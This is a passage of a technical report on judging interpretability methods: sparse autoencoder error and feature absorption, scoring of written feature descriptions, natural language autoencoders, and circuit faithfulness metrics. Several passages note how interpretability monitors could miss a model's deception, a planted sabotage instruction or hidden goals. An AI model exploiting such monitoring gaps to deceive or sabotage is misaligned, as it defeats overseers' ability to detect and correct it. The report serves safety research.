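Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models but not in others. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activation is more than 20 times the average size, and almost all of these are first tokens. Such rules are reasonable, but two teams with different rules can report very different errors for equally good dictionaries, so a target has to include the rule for excluding tokens.

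Delisle and Tan also found that error and sparsity do not indicate whether a dictionary is reproducible. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 several times from different random starts and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. TopK training allows many equally good ways to build up the dominant direction, and each run found a different one. When they added a penalty on feature strength, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while L0 and error changed by less than 1 per cent.

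### Structure in the unexplained part

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the remaining error is random noise, which researchers could ignore or average away. Using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear formula to predict each dictionary's error from the original activation. The formula typically accounted for about half of the error itself and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its size, which means the dictionaries were repeatedly missing the same kinds of content.

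Larger dictionaries had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear formula could not predict stayed roughly constant at a given L0, even as the number of features increased by orders of magnitude. New dictionaries trained on this part alone had higher error and less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part, which suggests that the unpredictable part contains few ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find. It also contributed to the model's extra loss in proportion to its size.

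Gao and colleagues also found that their measurements fitted best if they assumed a minimum error that no increase in dictionary size would remove. A planner who extends the early part of the curve in a straight line will therefore set a target that more features alone cannot reach. The pattern also means that explaining 90 per cent of the variance does not give investigators a 90 per cent chance of having captured a particular mechanism, because the missing tenth is not a random sample of what the model computes.

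### Lower error from less useful features

As dictionaries grow, some features split into narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also find new concepts. The two larger ones contained a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. Splitting can describe an activation more precisely, and investigators sometimes want the narrower distinctions. But neither the number of features nor the fall in error shows whether the added features represent new concepts or narrower versions of old ones.

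Absorption is a more serious fault, because it leaves gaps in features that look reliable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how dictionaries represent the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but it did not activate on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" carried the first-letter information instead. That feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it activated so strongly that it contributed about as much along that direction as the usual feature did. When the researchers removed this contribution, ablating the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

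This arrangement lowers the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each present at strength 1. Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along their sum reproduces the activation equally well with a penalty of only 1.41 (the square root of 2). Under TopK, it frees a place for another feature. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept always implies another in this way, and they found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it.

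Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well even when the one with the better L0 has less reliable features. This could be harmful in safety work. An investigator monitoring a deception feature might not notice that it does not activate on one common kind of deception because a narrower feature activates instead.

### Rare concepts and an unknown total

If a concept appears on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens, a dictionary that misses it completely raises total unexplained variance by about 0.00001 percentage points. If the omission also adds 5 to the model's loss on those tokens, the average loss rises by five millionths. Neither change would be visible in a published score, even if the concept were an instruction to sabotage a particular company's code.

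Templeton and colleagues measured which concepts their dictionaries contained. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. For several hundred elements, cities, animals and foods, they then compared whether a dictionary had a matching feature with how often the name appeared in the training text. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, this threshold is about once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

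A dictionary can capture information about a concept without having a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. But an investigator searching for a New York City feature would find nothing, and would have to know which combination to look for.

Researchers cannot measure the share of a model's concepts they have found, because nobody knows the total. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Those figures imply coverage of about 3 per cent. But 30 million is close to the full size of the largest dictionary, and most of its features were dead. Counting only the 12 million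 live features lowers the share to 1.2 per cent, and some of those are variants of one concept because of splitting. The billion is an informed guess, so revising it could change whether a target of 10 per cent of concepts had been met.

### What Google DeepMind learned from lowering the error

Google DeepMind's team made real progress in lowering this error before it turned to practical tasks. The method that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in April 2024 succeeded by the usual standards, needing about half as many active features as the old method for a comparable reconstruction. They also asked people to rate features without knowing which method had produced them. The ratings were similar, and the study could not establish that either method's features were easier to interpret.

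The team later wrote that it had learned little from its first months of work on these dictionaries about its main question, whether they could make any activation readable. It also did not know how low the error needed to be. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a more informative test. They trained some linear probes to detect harmful requests from Gemma's activations and others to do so from the dictionary's reconstructions of those activations. The probes trained on reconstructions did significantly worse on new kinds of prompts, apparently because the dictionary had discarded information that mattered for this task.

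Squared error does not detect such a loss because, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, it measures distance in activation space, not whether a particular fact can still be read from the reconstruction. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also reports disappointing probe results and warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

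Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising research on improving sparse autoencoders and advised others to spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They recommended choosing a known fault, working out its cause and checking that a change reduces it. Their example was Matryoshka autoencoders, a modest change to the training loss that appeared to make substantial progress on absorption. They still considered dictionaries promising for investigating unexplained behaviour, and had used them to find misleading patterns in their own test data.

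### Keeping the error as an engineering measure

Reconstruction error is still useful to people who build dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that when they held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the dictionary, squared error and the spliced model's loss fell together along a smooth curve. They also found that larger dictionaries generally did better on other tests, such as whether a single feature could detect a known concept. Templeton and colleagues had no definitive test of quality, but in their experience dictionaries with a low training loss tended to have interpretable features.

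Zhuo and colleagues provide the most recent evidence in its favour. Their lower error led to more complete circuits, in which features carried more of the influence and unexplained remainders carried less. The measurements also exposed faults in training. Cross-Layer BatchTopK had the lowest error of all during training, at 26.98 per cent, but its error rose to 29.04 per cent on new text because its fixed thresholds were too high for rare features. Much of JumpReLU's dictionary was wasted on dead features.

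These comparisons kept the model, text and purpose the same and changed only the training method or dictionary size. Comparing scores across models is much riskier. The gap between 99.96 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and 65 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet is not evidence that researchers understand Qwen better. Open collections of dictionaries make controlled comparisons easier for outsiders. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, covers several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including some that use only part of their parameters for each token.

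An engineering target should also cover the error in individual layers, not just the average over layers. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, Per-Layer TopK left roughly 5 to 12 per cent of the variance unexplained in the first few layers but more than 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK lowered the error in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Templeton and colleagues chose a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected it to contain the most interesting abstract features, so the layers with the lowest error may also have the fewest interesting features.

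A team building on the ByteDance work could promise to leave no more than 35 per cent unexplained in any layer of Qwen3-8B-Base by a given date. It would keep 32,768 features per layer and 360 active features per token, use the same rule for discarding outliers, and test on text not used in training. It should also report the error outside any dominant direction and the model's loss, so that readers can see whether the improvement extends to the parts of the activation that the model uses.

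## Scoring written explanations of a model's internal states

Even a dictionary with low reconstruction error provides only a numbered list of directions (features). Before anyone can use a feature, for example to monitor for deception, someone has to describe in words what it responds to, and that description can be wrong. Large dictionaries have millions of features, so researchers have language models write the descriptions and usually score them too.

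### Predicting activity from a description

OpenAI researchers set the pattern with single neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 was highly active and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a set of passages. This procedure is called simulation:

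simulation score = correlation between predicted and true activity across all tokens

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activity, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation to it. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

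A description can score highly and still miss a large part of what activates a neuron. Suppose that on the six words "The dog slept near the barn" a neuron has activity 8 on "dog", 2 on "barn" and 0 elsewhere. From the description "mentions of dogs", a simulator predicts 10 on "dog" and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is 0.97, although the description misses "barn", one of the two words that activate the neuron. The score depends mostly on strong activity, and researchers usually strengthen this effect by testing on a mixture of random passages and passages where the neuron is most active.

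### Telling active text from inactive text

A dictionary feature is off for almost all text, so knowing when it is on matters more than knowing exactly how strong it is. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore treated a description as a test for sorting text. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text carry marks, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. With equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the score is:

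balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active texts accepted + share of inactive texts rejected)

Guessing gives a score of 50 per cent on both fuzzing and detection. In one test on a Gemma 2 model, the median description scored 76 per cent on fuzzing and 74 per cent on detection, while descriptions assigned at random scored 51 per cent on both. Scoring 100,000 features with an open Llama model cost an estimated $676 by fuzzing and $588 by detection, against at least $3,600 by simulation. Fuzzing scores agreed most closely with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

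Fuzzing and detection can give the same description very different scores. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, the description referred to verbs that connect a subject with further details, typically in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 90 per cent on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised such verbs once they were marked, but only 43 per cent on detection, because the description was too vague about which texts contained them. An investigator who wants to search transcripts for a feature needs the detection score.

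The mix of texts also affects the score. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the judge 14 texts per feature, 10 of them random. If the score is the share of correct answers, a judge that rejects every text gets 71 per cent. The same judge would get 50 per cent in the tests that Paulo and colleagues ran.

An overly broad description can also easily score well when the inactive texts are random. Suppose a feature is active on the word "Mercury" only when it means the planet. Given the description "the word Mercury", a scorer would accept all 100 active texts and probably reject all 100 random ones, since hardly any would contain the word. The description would then score 100 per cent. If 50 of the inactive texts were about the metal, the scorer would wrongly accept those and the score would fall to 75 per cent. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such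 difficult cases among texts that activate similar features.

They also give a real example of a description that was too narrow. A model shown only the strongest examples of one feature described it as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. A model shown examples from the whole range of strengths added zones, cushions and words such as "Buffy". When tested across that range, the narrow description scored 74 per cent on detection and the fuller one 93 per cent. A test on the strongest examples alone would have hidden the difference. But wider sampling does not always help. For a feature about food, it produced a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 54 per cent, while the description based on the strongest examples scored 89 per cent.

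### Scores that need no description

Some test sets give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public library of features and their descriptions. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive texts but 1.9 in active ones. A rule given the number of marks in the inactive texts, but no descriptions, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that read the descriptions.

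This does not show that the language models relied on the marks. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of the Llama model that produced some of the stored results barely changed. Chen could not repeat the test on the other model because Google had retired it. The study also did not show that published rankings of features or dictionaries were wrong. But a score such as 84 per cent means little unless readers know what a rule that ignores the description would score on the same texts. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score beside every result, and counts a result as evidence about a description only if the description beats that rule and a shuffled description does not.

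OpenAI's early simulation scores have a similar weakness. On 400 of the neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the true activity. The released files list each neuron's five most activating passages first, and predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.23. GPT-4 did not see this order, but the comparison shows that a simulator could get much of the score by recognising the most activating passages without knowing which tokens in them activate the neuron.

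### Rebuilding an activation from text

All these methods describe one neuron or feature at a time, and they miss whatever the dictionary missed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduces a method that describes a whole activation in ordinary English, with no dictionary. It uses two language models, both trained from copies of the model under study.

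The first model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation, with the activation itself replacing one token's vector. It then writes four or five short passages. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only this text from the verbaliser. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a final learned function converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

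Untrained copies produce nonsense because they have never met an activation in place of a word. The team therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Joint training then repeats three steps:

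1. The verbaliser writes descriptions for a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor estimates each activation from its description, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared error.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors.

The third step uses reinforcement learning because the verbaliser affects the error only through the words it produces. An added penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its original style.

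The score is the share of variance explained, which researchers also use for sparse dictionaries, but here the team first scales every activation to the same length, so the score ignores differences in size. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

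### Do better reconstructions mean better explanations?

The reconstruction score does not require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, the descriptions in some runs degenerated into gibberish while the scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished systems for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied on the ordinary meaning of the words.

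They also used five tests with known answers, on three Claude models, to check whether the descriptions contained facts that the activation should hold. In one test, the model had read about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a small square always marked the right option or always marked a wrong one, and the description had to reveal which. Results improved on all five tests as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the score of the version for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

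That version also had the lowest reconstruction scores of the three throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to rank explanations of different models by reconstruction score. The team says that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests show that descriptions improve during training, but not whether they reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

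More recently, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that the improvement can stop or reverse on the smaller model Qwen3-8B. The paper tracked several tests over 500 rounds of training. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, but descriptions then became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a passage of prose was written, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Details useful for rebuilding the activation may have crowded out details useful to an investigator.

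A description can help rebuild an activation by copying the input, without explaining the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of text, without a description, explained 64 per cent of the variance, compared with about 80 per cent for the full system. The quoting had not yet made the descriptions noticeably less useful on their tests. Still, anyone who reports a score of 0.8 should also report the score that quoting the input alone would achieve.

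### False statements in fluent text

The descriptions read smoothly but often contain invented details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split descriptions into claims about the input and check each against the text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training.

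Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false ones usually had some connection to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The team also tried checking claims with the reconstructor, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. In practice, the researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm anything important by another method.

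Bazzani and Mossing tried to remove the errors through training, using a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vague. For example, one source text came from a Korean language programme that was giving away Cornell gift cards. The description produced without the reward wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the one produced with it referred to an academic event in a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate without making them much vaguer.

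Their measure of accuracy explains why a target for it needs care:

claim accuracy = correct claims about the text ÷ (correct + incorrect claims about the text)

If claim accuracy is the percentage of a description's claims that are correct, a description with six correct claims and four incorrect ones scores 60 per cent, while one with only two vague but correct claims scores 100. A team could therefore meet a target for claim accuracy by having its system produce fewer, vaguer claims, unless the target also sets a minimum number of specific, correct claims.

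Checking against the text works only for claims about the text. Investigators care more about claims such as "the model is planning to deceive the user", which no transcript can confirm. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction cannot test these claims even in principle. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to locate the activation, the second could be false or missing without changing the score. The deletion experiment fits their view. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false ones, as one would expect if the score depends on closeness rather than truth.

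Their argument applies to the training score, but the Anthropic team also has other evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line suggested that it planned to end the next one with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time. The method has also helped auditing agents find a planted problem, and Anthropic used it when checking Opus 4.6 before release. Šekrst and Geld accept that such independent checks work for ordinary behaviour, but point out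 that nobody has a known answer to check against for a production model's hidden goals, where the tool is most needed.

### What a target would guarantee

A target for feature descriptions might require that 90 per cent of a dictionary's live features score at least 90 per cent on detection, with half of the inactive texts chosen to resemble the active ones. A reader could then usually predict from a description which texts of that kind activate the feature. The target should also fix the dictionary's size and reconstruction error, because Paulo and colleagues found that dictionaries with more features get higher scores. The target would not measure a feature's effect on the model's output. One feature in their study made the model produce words related to reputation, but a description of the input text that activates it scored only 60 per cent on detection.

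Meeting a reconstruction target of 0.8 for a natural language autoencoder would guarantee that one reconstructor can recover most of the variation in one layer's activations from text alone. The team would also have to name the exact model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder still worked on lightly retrained versions of its original model, but that reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model they tried. Even a perfect score would not measure how information moves between layers. Running the verbaliser on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so a target for whole transcripts has to specify which tokens to sample.

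A team that promises true statements about a model's reasoning would have to count successful interventions. It could select 100 descriptions that attribute a plan to the model, edit the plan in each, and record how often the model's behaviour changes to match. It would then compare that rate with the rate for edits of the same size in a random direction.

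## Measuring how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for

Dictionaries and written descriptions don't show how a model gets from its input to its answer. Researchers who propose a circuit to explain this can test it by switching off the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### From a behaviour to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a set of prompts that call for it.
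2. Choose an output measure. A common one is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right next token minus its score for a particular wrong one.
3. Choose the components of the circuit. These are usually whole MLPs and attention heads, the units that work side by side in the attention part of each layer. Some circuits also specify which connections between components count.
4. Ablate everything outside the circuit.
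5. Compare the result with that of the intact model.

The usual way to express the comparison is a normalised score:

faithfulness = (circuit's result − empty circuit's result) ÷ (full model's result − empty circuit's result)

The empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can exceed 1 because some components make the right answer less likely, and ablating them improves the result.

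The full model always scores 1, so a high score means little unless the circuit is small. Researchers therefore also ask whether the circuit is complete, meaning that it contains every component the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal, meaning that it contains only components needed for the behaviour.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied all three criteria to the circuit that GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, uses to name the indirect object of a sentence. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should lead to "Mary". The team generated prompts from 15 templates and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining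 name to the output.

The team ablated a head by replacing its activation with its average activation over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated.

The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary". The circuit's result was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, or about 22 to 1. The team reported this as a gap of 13 per cent, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. That calculation leaves out the empty circuit, which amounts to assuming that its logit difference is zero. Other assumed values give different scores:

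| Assumed result of the empty circuit | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.10 ÷ 4.56 | 90% |
| 0 | 3.10 ÷ 3.56 | 87% |
| 1 | 2.10 ÷ 2.56 | 82% |
| 2.5 | 0.60 ÷ 1.06 | 57% |

Zero is a reasonable guess here, because a model without information about the names should not favour either one. A large positive value would mean that the ablation had left some information about the answer intact. A report of faithfulness should therefore give all three results, not just the ratio.

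The team discovered why faithfulness is not enough when it ablated all the main name-copying heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had been doing something else took over the copying. A circuit without these backup heads can be perfectly faithful, since they hardly matter until something else fails. To find such omissions, the team removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared what was left:

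incompleteness for a set of heads = |result of circuit without the set − result of full model without the set|

A complete circuit should have a small gap for every subset of its heads. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team could only sample them. Random subsets and whole functional groups gave small gaps, but a search for large gaps found some as large as 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference.

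A simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer came within 0.1 of the full model. By faithfulness alone, it was at least as good as the 26-head circuit, but removing random sets of heads from both it and the model was enough to show that it was incomplete.

For minimality, Wang and colleagues looked for a situation in which each component mattered:

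minimality score of a component = |result of circuit without a chosen set − result without the set and the component|

They found a suitable set for every component, though for some the effect was only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding another mention of "John" instead had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, but the result is still a kind of evidence that a faithfulness score cannot provide.

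### How the ablation changes the score

Two years later, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent, although this version matches the original hypothesis most closely. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Replacing activations with those from another prompt (resampling) instead of an average also lowered it, at least for whole-head ablation.

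Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose that on one prompt the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3, while on another they are 0.5 and 1:

averages first: (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 0.5) = 89 per cent

percentages first: (75% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 138 per cent

The original study averaged the scores before converting them to percentages. Taking percentages first also gave substantially higher scores on its circuit. Scores on individual prompts ranged very widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend measuring the worst case as well as the average.

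No single kind of ablation is the correct one, because whether a connection matters can depend on how it is ablated. For example, one tiny transformer runs a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only information about token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the information, and the connection becomes essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to fail on this model because the tests used one kind of ablation to search and another to score the results. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when the search and the scoring used the same kind.

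The choice of ablation thus helps define what is being measured. Miller and colleagues suggest ablating with zeros if the indirect-object circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and with averages if the circuit should only choose between names.

A circuit's score also depends on the prompts used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports indirect-object circuits that keep 5 per cent of GPT-2's connections. One, found on ordinary prompts with two people, scored 0.07 on prompts of that kind, −0.41 on prompts with filler and −0.62 on prompts with three people. This is weak evidence about how well good circuits generalise, because the circuit barely captured the behaviour even on the kind of prompt it was found on. But if a target names only "indirect-object identification", a team could pick the prompt variant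 with the best result.

Researchers must also choose whether to compare a circuit's answers with the correct answers or with the model's. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares them with the model's to test whether circuits reproduce its mistakes. If a model picks the wrong name on 10 of 100 prompts and a circuit is right on all 100, the circuit is more accurate than the model but agrees with it on only 90 prompts and explains none of its errors. Such errors may be what safety researchers most need to explain.

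### Comparing circuits with random ones

A faithfulness of 87 per cent is easier to judge when compared with the score of a random circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) made this comparison for circuits from earlier research. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections.

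The team also set three stricter tests. In the first, the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. In the second, ablating the circuit should leave nothing that predicts the model's performance on the task. In the third, removing any connection in the circuit should do more harm than removing an irrelevant one added at random.

Two circuits that researchers built into small models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers discovered in trained models, the circuit for continuing repeated text passed two tests and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The indirect-object circuit and one for comparing years passed none.

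A circuit that always scores slightly below the model would fail the first test, so failing it can be a minor fault. The third result is more useful for setting a target. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the year-comparison circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The earlier minimality check could not find these unnecessary connections because it tested heads, not connections.

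The damage done by removing a circuit turned out to be a poor measure by itself. On two tasks, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit when activations were replaced with those from altered prompts.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check only which components matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test an explanation of what each component does, such as "this head detects the repeated name". The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the model carries out each step. A program then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

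In Redwood's example, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D reports whether at least one check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C do not matter. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the program can replace A's activation with the one from a run on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. It can replace C's activation with one from any input. The program makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, working back from the output to the input, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

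This test is stricter than ordinary ablation because it also replaces activations inside the circuit. Suppose A really responds to the exact value of the first number, and later components use that value. An ordinary faithfulness test would leave A untouched and miss the error, but a swap from 5 to 8 would disrupt the output.

Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activation with one resampled from another input, rather than with zero or an average, because the model actually produces resampled activations. Resampling tests whether the component carries relevant information about the particular input, rather than whether the model could do without the component.

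The method does not rule out every wrong explanation, because it tests only whether the model treats two inputs alike when the explanation implies it should. It also takes a lot of compute. The full version follows every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Proofs of performance

Causal scrubbing samples its replacements, so it can miss a rare input on which the explanation fails, whereas a proof covers every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a model's accuracy cannot fall below a certain level. The proof assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt performance most, whereas an ablation would use a typical value.

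They worked with one-layer transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The models do this by paying far more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all, but a proof that uses the explanation is much shorter. These are averages over 151 trained models:

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
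|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Split the model into three paths and check each one | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The true accuracy is 99.92 per cent in every row, but the accuracy that the explanation can guarantee falls, and for some short strategies it fell to almost nothing. A good explanation should be faithful and simple, and the pair of numbers measures both. A more faithful explanation gives a higher guarantee, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can grade any mechanistic explanation this way, whichever method produced it.

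The obstacle is noise, the small irregularities in each part of a trained network that no explanation covers. In normal use they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination. In networks with a single layer, Gross and colleagues found that these allowances compound from one component to the next until the guarantee is useless. A proof also needs a formal definition of the behaviour, which exists for "return the largest number" but not for "do not deceive the user". At present, a target based on proofs makes sense for little beyond small models with exact tasks.

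### The MIB benchmark

Teams computed faithfulness in so many ways that they could not compare their methods from their papers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the prompts, models and measures. It has two tracks, four tasks and five models. The tasks include indirect-object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

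The first track compares methods for finding circuits. A single circuit size would favour whichever method happened to suit it, so each method submits circuits of many sizes, and the benchmark plots normalised faithfulness against size. Two numbers summarise the curve:

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under the faithfulness curve

circuit-model distance (CMD) = area between the faithfulness curve and a constant value of 1

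A higher CPR and a lower CMD are better. Outperforming the model improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. For example, if a circuit scores 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0 at five equally spaced sizes, using simple averages as a stand-in for area gives a CPR of 0.88 and a CMD of 0.20. If the third score were 1.0, the CPR would drop to 0.84 and the CMD would improve to 0.16. CPR suits a team that wants to find the components that help with a task, while CMD suits one that wants to reproduce the model, including the heads that work against the right answer.

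Two families of methods did best. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the separate effects of ablating each component or connection, all in one go, which is much faster than ablating them one by one. Mask optimisation attaches a switch to each component or connection and trains the switches to keep performance high with as few as possible turned on.

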